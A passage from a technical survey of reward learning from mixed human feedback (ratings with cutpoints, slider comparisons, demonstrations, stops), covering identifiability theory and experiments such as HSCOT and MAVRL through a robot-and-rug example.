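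With the right cutpoints, a middling score is evidence against both a zero penalty for the rug and a very large one. A single comparison of A with B can't provide evidence against both, because the probability of choosing B only rises with the penalty. However, the robot has to know how strict the owner is to interpret the score. Adding 10 to every return and every cutpoint leaves all the predictions unchanged, so ratings alone can't show whether high scores are due to a generous owner or a well-behaved robot.

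Cutpoints make the ratings model resemble the 2020 formalism, because F(ψ_k − R(ξ)) is exactly the probability, at β = 1, that the person prefers an imaginary run with return ψ_k to the run they are rating. With two scores there is one cutpoint, and the model becomes the two-option rule for praise and punishment, with the cutpoint as the return the person expected. A longer scale has more cutpoints, and the designer has to supply or estimate all of them.

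Bıyık describes an earlier use of the same kind of likelihood, for tuning the gait of a leg exoskeleton. The wearer rates each gait as bad, neutral or good and compares it with the previous one. The ratings help the algorithm avoid gaits that feel unsafe, and the comparisons distinguish between gaits with the same rating. A rating on a scale of K scores can carry up to log₂ K bits, or 1.6 bits for three scores, while a comparison carries at most 1. In that work the cutpoints were fixed because estimating them during learning can take too much computation.

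Baur and colleagues let the robot infer the cutpoints along with the reward. In their simulations, they set the cutpoints so that each of five scores covered about a fifth of the segments. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues instead divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals. If most of a robot's runs are terrible and a few are excellent, equal intervals give nearly all the terrible runs a 1, while equal-sized groups spread them over several scores. People might rate in either way, and neither paper checked its scheme against human ratings.

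### Rating the difference between two runs

Bıyık also describes a way to get a number without asking for an absolute score. The person sees two trajectories and moves a slider towards the better one, further if the preference is stronger. Without noise, the position of the slider is

$$q = \frac{R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)}{\varrho\,\delta},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and ϱ is the fraction of that difference at which the person pushes the slider all the way to one end.

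A comparison between B and A from an owner who makes no mistakes shows only that the penalty is at least 1, while a slider can show its exact value. If the end of the slider stands for a difference of 10 and the owner moves it 0.4 of the way towards B, then B is better by 4, so the penalty is 3. Bıyık proves that without noise, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than comparisons of the same pairs.

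But people differ in how readily they push a slider to the end. If the end stands for a difference of 25 for this owner, the same answer means that B is better by 10 and the penalty is 6. So the robot has to infer both ϱ and the reward from answers about several pairs.

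## 2025 and 2026: learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

Once every label has a likelihood, the robot can combine comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops by multiplying the likelihoods. But a second kind of feedback is only worth collecting if it provides information about the reward that more of the first kind wouldn't, or provides the same information with less effort.

### What unlimited feedback would reveal

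Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a robot could learn from unlimited feedback of a single kind if people behaved exactly as its model assumes. They treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. This is harmless if the robot would do the same thing with either. If g(R) is whatever the robot computes from the reward, such as an optimal policy, the feedback is sufficient when

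$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Some changes to a reward function are hard to detect. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the rug penalty is 3 and there is no discounting. We add 2 to the reward for entering the first rug cell and subtract 2 from the reward for leaving it. These cancel on any run that reaches the goal, so path A still returns 0 and a demonstrator would behave as before. But a clip that ends on the first rug cell now scores 2 more, so comparisons between clips can reveal the change.

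Redistribution, another such change, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, a demonstrator treats it exactly like an action that always earns 5.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without errors | Everything except which actions are optimal | Yes |
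| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips with Boltzmann errors | Only the reward for moves that can't happen | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips without errors | At least the scale; in some environments, much more | Not always, if outcomes are random |

Comparisons reveal more when they contain errors, for the same reason that the owner's lapses revealed the size of the rug penalty. But that row of the table relies on the strong assumptions that errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, that the robot knows β, and that people compare clips of any length, even an empty one.

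Comparisons made without errors can still fail because they show only the order of the outcomes. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, that order doesn't show whether the prize is large enough to make gambling worthwhile.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that two sources reveal more together than either alone if each can settle something the other can't. But they find that most sources leave similar things open within a single environment, and the table shows that most are enough to find an optimal policy there. A designer with unlimited, correctly modelled data would therefore have little reason to mix kinds of feedback. The practical case for mixing them depends on labels being scarce or the models being wrong.

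### Five labels or unlimited labels

Larian and colleagues studied what happens when labels are scarce. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the teacher never makes mistakes. In a small gridworld with two features, they drew random labels 100 times for each label budget and measured the share of possible weightings that still fit the labels. With five labels of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest share, while corrections came third and stops came last. With unlimited labels, comparisons left the smallest share, followed by corrections, and stops again came last.

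The rug example shows why demonstrations end up teaching the robot less than comparisons do. If an owner whose penalty p is 3 demonstrates path B, the robot learns that p is at least 1. Further demonstrations from the same start can't set an upper limit, because the best path never touches the rug. The owner prefers path A, which returns 6 − 2p, to a run that halts after one move and returns −1, so a comparison of the two shows that p is at most 3.5. Neither run is optimal, so no demonstration would have ranked them.

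Larian and colleagues prove that the set of all possible comparisons narrows down the reward more than the set of all possible demonstrations. Every inequality from a demonstration puts an optimal trajectory above another trajectory from the same start, and comparing those two trajectories would give the same inequality. A reward that satisfies every possible comparison therefore satisfies every possible demonstration. The comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of rewards if they also rank some pair that the demonstrations don't, and Larian and colleagues assume that such a pair exists.

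They use the same argument for the other two kinds. A correction compares only trajectories with the same starting point. A stop compares a run with a shortened version of itself, so it reveals nothing about features that the run never encounters. (As printed, the definitions for corrections and stops omit the condition that the chosen trajectory really is the better one, but the proofs need it.)

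This makes the theorem true almost by definition, because its comparisons can pair any two trajectories, including every pair that the other kinds of feedback produce. The theorem also holds only when outcomes are predictable. For example, if a faultless demonstrator takes Knox and colleagues' gamble, we learn that the prize is at least 10, which we couldn't learn from comparisons between the gamble's outcomes.

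Larian and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 20 labels, which a person might realistically provide, and demonstrations left the smallest set of fitting weightings at every budget. Comparisons came close at 15 to 20 labels but never overtook demonstrations, although one passage in the paper says that they do. With corrections and stops, the set stopped shrinking while many weightings still fitted.

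### One room or several

No kind of feedback can reveal a trade-off that never arises. Suppose a doormat lies against the rug, so that every route over the rug crosses equal numbers of rug and mat cells. Feedback from this room can reveal only the sum of the two penalties. Adding feedback from a second room with a rug but no mat would make it possible to tell the penalties apart.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two trajectories in the second room differ in a way that no combination of differences in the first room can reproduce. Then some vector u is at right angles to every difference in the first room but not to every difference in the second. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights changes no comparison in the first room, but a large enough multiple of the right sign reverses one in the second. They also compute the feasible sets for 200 random layouts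 of a 2 × 3 grid. The feasible set is a thin wedge for some layouts and covers much of the reward space for others.

Their algorithm, HSCOT, therefore chooses environments before it chooses labels. It lists every inequality that any label in any training environment could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities, then picks labels within the chosen environments the same way. The researchers tested it on 50 gridworlds and 50 worlds containing lava, holding out ten of each. The learned rewards gave zero regret on the held-out gridworlds and almost zero on the held-out lava worlds, whichever kind of feedback the algorithm used. The same number of randomly chosen labels gave higher regret.

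HSCOT also needed fewer environments than random choice. It used an average of 4.3 versus 5.2 for demonstrations in the gridworlds, and 12.0 versus 15.0 for stops in the lava worlds.

Stops had narrowed down the reward the least in the earlier analysis, but with random labels in the lava worlds they worked better than comparisons. The stops clustered just before the lava, where the largest penalty was, while most random pairs of runs hardly differed in how much lava they touched. A label's value depends on where it falls as well as on its kind. HSCOT has to know the true reward to choose labels, so it suits an expert planning how to teach a robot, not a robot deciding what to ask.

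A new environment can also change how likely each outcome is. Suppose the action that led to a prize of 10 half the time now does so 90% of the time. Its average reward is now 9, but a robot that learned the equivalent reward of 5 for every outcome still values the action at 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities differ between two environments, a reward can fit the first one perfectly and still give actions any value in the second. A designer can prevent this by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, but then the robot can't learn a reward that depends on the outcome.

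### When the feedback is enough

Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* instead measures how much the robot could still lose. If 𝓡 is the feasible reward set and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, the uninformativeness of the feedback is

$$I = \min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

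If a faultless owner has picked B over A, the penalty could still be 3 or 6. For crossing the same room, the uninformativeness is 0, because path B is best under both penalties. If instead the only way round takes 12 moves and returns −2, going round returns 2 less than crossing the rug when the penalty is 3, and crossing returns 4 less than going round when it is 6. A robot that has to commit to one route should therefore go round, and the uninformativeness is 2. Asking the owner to compare path A with the halted run would reduce it to 0, because the owner prefers A if the penalty is 3 and the halted run if it is 6.

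This gives a designer a reason to stop collecting feedback even if it hasn't identified the whole reward. However, the guarantee holds only if the true reward is in 𝓡, and if the labels are hard inequalities, a single mistake by the owner can exclude it.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared the kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model on each of their six simulated types. They used six environments with walking or swimming robots, one with a robot arm, and three with cars. Each dataset contained 10,000 labels. They then trained a new agent on each learned reward.

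With error-free labels, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In each environment, at least one other type of feedback did at least as well as comparisons.

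Descriptions probably succeeded because of how the researchers simulated them. A program grouped similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters and labelled each with its average true reward, so the descriptions together closely approximated the reward function. No person could accurately score thousands of combinations of joint angles and motor commands.

Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. They shifted ratings and descriptions by random amounts and distorted the states and actions in demonstrations. They also shifted the rewards used to decide comparisons, which most often flipped comparisons between options with similar rewards. As the errors grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's behaviour, especially with corrections.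 The researchers suggest that the errors made the model rely less on pairs that were almost equal.

A learned reward's correlation with the true one did not reliably predict the agent's behaviour. In Ant, learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the agents did badly. In Humanoid, correlations were lower, yet some agents did nearly as well as the experts, particularly with demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues' analysis helps explain this. Shaping can change the reward of every step without changing the best policy, so a useful reward may correlate weakly with the true one. A reward that is accurate almost everywhere can also mislead an agent if it is too high in the few places the agent learns to seek out.

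Metz and colleagues also tried combining the six reward models. They standardised each model's predictions to the same average and spread, then took the mean. A second version gave more weight to models with more certain predictions. In Half Cheetah, the combination matched the best single feedback type, but in Walker2d it did no better than the average single type. In preliminary tests on Half Cheetah that combined two types at a time, every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone.

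Averaging ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. Suppose the owner picks path B over path A and also rates A "neutral", with the cutpoints at −2 and 2. At β = 0.5, the comparison alone gives an average penalty of 4.0 and the rating alone gives 3.0. Averaging these estimates gives 3.5, while multiplying the likelihoods gives 3.1, close to the rating's estimate, because the rating is much stronger evidence. Standardising can make the problem worse because it scales up the random predictions of a model that has learned nothing until they vary as much as those of a good model.

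### One posterior for four kinds of feedback

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* mentions earlier robots that learned from corrections, demonstrations and rankings together. According to Baur and colleagues, one such method required the designer to decide how much each kind of feedback should count. Their method, MAVRL, instead estimates one posterior over rewards from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It extends AVRIL, a 2021 method that learns from demonstrations alone. Other researchers have since applied AVRIL to reward models for language.

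Because the exact posterior is intractable, MAVRL uses variational inference, which picks a simpler distribution q and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Each training step works as follows:

1. A neural network called the encoder takes a state and an action and predicts the mean μ and variance σ² of the reward.
2. The algorithm draws a reward R = μ + σε for each state and action in the batch, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. This form lets training adjust μ and σ by following gradients.
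3. A second network estimates Q, the long-run value of each action. Demonstrations and stops need it because their likelihoods compare an action with its alternatives.
4. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood (the Boltzmann rule for comparisons and demonstrations, cutpoints for ratings and accumulated mistakes for stops), which gives the probability of the labels under the sampled rewards.
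5. A penalty keeps q close to the prior, under which every reward has mean 0 and variance 1. Where no feedback applies, the rewards stay uncertain.
6. A consistency term ties the two networks together. The reward of a step should equal Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. On path B, the value is 9 before the last move and 8 before the one preceding it, so without discounting the earlier move has a reward of 8 − 9 = −1.

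Training maximises the total

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_m} \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log p_m(y \mid R, Q)\big] - \lambda_{KL}\, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda_{TD}\, L_{TD},$$

where D_m contains the labels of kind m, p_m is their likelihood, p is the prior, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and L_TD is the consistency term. To add another kind of feedback, a designer only has to supply its likelihood.

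Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to weight the kinds of feedback by hand. But the formula as written averages the labels within each kind and then adds the averages, whereas a true posterior would count every label. One demonstration can therefore influence the result as much as 64 comparisons. In one set of experiments, the tuning procedure could switch on importance weighting, which might correct for this.

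MAVRL makes other approximations. Because q gives each state and action its own independent distribution, it can't represent knowing that the penalties for the rug and the mat add up to 6 without knowing how they split. The consistency term uses the action the agent took next. In clips of an agent acting at random, that makes Q the value of continuing at random, while the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops require the value of acting optimally.

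### More kinds or just more labels

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three 10 × 10 grids and three standard control tasks. On the grids, the full mixture had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. Each single-kind test used only that kind's share, so the mixture had more labels as well as more kinds. The researchers therefore ran a second test with the same total budget for every combination, which was 256 labels for Lunar Lander and 64 elsewhere. A score of 0 means acting at random, and 100 means matching an agent trained on the true reward:

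| Environment | Best single kind | All four kinds | Equal budget: best single kind | Equal budget: best pair | Equal budget: all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84 (stops) | 100 | 62 (ratings) | 99 | 62 |
| Sparse grid | 95 (demonstrations) | 100 | 70 (comparisons) | 88 | 53 |
| Trap grid | 78 (comparisons) | 95 | 75 (comparisons) | 76 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 100 (demonstrations) | 98 | 100 (ratings, stops) | 100 | 100 |
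| Cart Pole | 100 (ratings) | 100 | 100 (all) | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 (demonstrations) | 94 | 116 (demonstrations) | 101 | 112 |

In the first test, the full mixture beat each kind of feedback used alone on all three grids. With equal label budgets, it was no better than the best single kind on one grid and clearly worse on the other two, so much of its original advantage probably came from the additional labels. Some pairs still did very well. The best pair scored 99 on the cliff grid, where neither kind in the pair scored above 62 alone. The control tasks don't settle whether combining kinds helps, because several single kinds had near-perfect scores on two of them.

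In Lunar Lander, adding the other three kinds of feedback to the demonstrations lowered the score from 116 to 94. If the inference were exact and the likelihoods correct, extra labels couldn't make the robot perform worse on average. The simulated labels closely followed the assumed likelihoods, so the drop more likely comes from MAVRL's approximations or its training than from incorrect likelihoods.

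A demonstration usually takes a person longer than a comparison, so an equal number of labels doesn't mean equal effort. Baur and colleagues also tuned each combination over 125 to 200 trials and scored each trial by the true reward, which a designer who needs to learn the reward doesn't have.

For the grids, they also compared the learned and true rewards using EPIC distance, which ignores shaping, scale and constant shifts. A distance of 0 means the two rewards are equivalent. The full mixture had the lowest distance on two grids and the second-lowest on the third, but the values were still between 0.38 and 0.52. On the cliff grid, it scored 100 with a distance of 0.48, so good behaviour didn't require an accurate reward, as in Metz and colleagues' experiments.

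MAVRL's joint inference did better than the approach of Metz and colleagues, who averaged separately trained reward models. Averaging scored 94 on the sparse grid, 55 on the cliff grid, 47 on the trap grid and 60 in Lunar Lander. MAVRL had scored 100, 100, 95 and 94 on the same tasks in the first test.

Baur and colleagues also compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the posterior by drawing many candidate rewards. MAVRL did as well or better on the grids and took about 5 seconds per training run, compared with about 155 for MCMC. MCMC has to solve a planning problem inside its loop, which makes it impractical for tasks like Lunar Lander, where MAVRL took 47 seconds.

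The researchers then changed the environments without relearning the rewards. When they made the agent's actions in the grids more random, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback held up better than rewards learned from one kind, and better than direct imitation. In Lunar Lander, stronger gravity and wind severely affected the imitating agent, while rewards learned from all four kinds or from demonstrations alone were more robust.

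### When one kind of label is wrong

Baur and colleagues also corrupted the labels while MAVRL went on assuming that they were reliable. The simulated person chose almost at random in comparisons, demonstrated very poorly, rated noisily or was much slower to press stop than the model expected. The table shows the scores before and after:

| Corrupted labels | Cliff grid, that kind alone | Cliff grid, all four kinds | Sparse grid, that kind alone | Sparse grid, all four kinds |
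|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four | | 100 → 43 | | 100 → 50 |

The mixture could make up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. On these two grids, corrupting all four kinds of feedback did about as much harm as corrupting demonstrations alone. On the trap grid, bad demonstrations lowered the score from 95 to 73, and corrupting all four kinds lowered it to 54. With only ten runs per setting, the standard errors are as large as 17 points.

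Each of these mixtures contained one demonstration among 385 labels. The formula's averaging may have given that demonstration as much influence as all 64 comparisons. MAVRL also assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations, when the true value was 0.1. At a β of 10, an action that falls 0.5 short of the best has a likelihood of at most 1 in 148 under the true reward, and a poor demonstration contains many such actions. Random answers to comparisons, by contrast, tend to cancel out. A designer could reduce the danger by assuming a lower β for demonstrations or by estimating it, which MAVRL allows but this test didn't try.

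### Labels from people

Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues used only simulated feedback, and Brown and colleagues also tested LEOPARD with simulated labels. Baur and colleagues generated each kind of label from essentially the same model that MAVRL used to interpret it, so their results are good evidence that the inference works when those models are right. The corruption test goes a little further, but it changes only how often and how badly the simulated person errs. It doesn't test whether people judge behaviour in a different way.

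The simulated errors were also independent across kinds of feedback, but one misunderstanding can affect all the feedback a person gives. Suppose the owner doesn't know that the robot's wheels stain the rug, and would otherwise assign a penalty of 3 to crossing it. The owner picks path A over path B in a comparison and later demonstrates A when both paths are open. At β = 0.5, these two labels raise the robot's probability that crossing the rug is harmless from 0.33 to 0.97. Both labels come from the same mistake, even though they seem to confirm each other, and a third kind of feedback would probably repeat that mistake.

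The seven participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study gave two kinds of feedback, but for a reward they had been assigned. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested its rating-based method, R4, with eight people. Unlike the simulated rater, these people often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns. They also differed in how many of the available scores they used and how often they used each one. R4 still learned well from these ratings, with only a small gap in performance.

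MAVRL's rating model could fit one person's uneven use of the scale by moving the cutpoints. If several people supply the ratings, each may need their own cutpoints. But moving the cutpoints can't explain why one person gives different ratings to two runs with the same return. The model would treat that difference as noise, even if the person had noticed something that the return leaves out.
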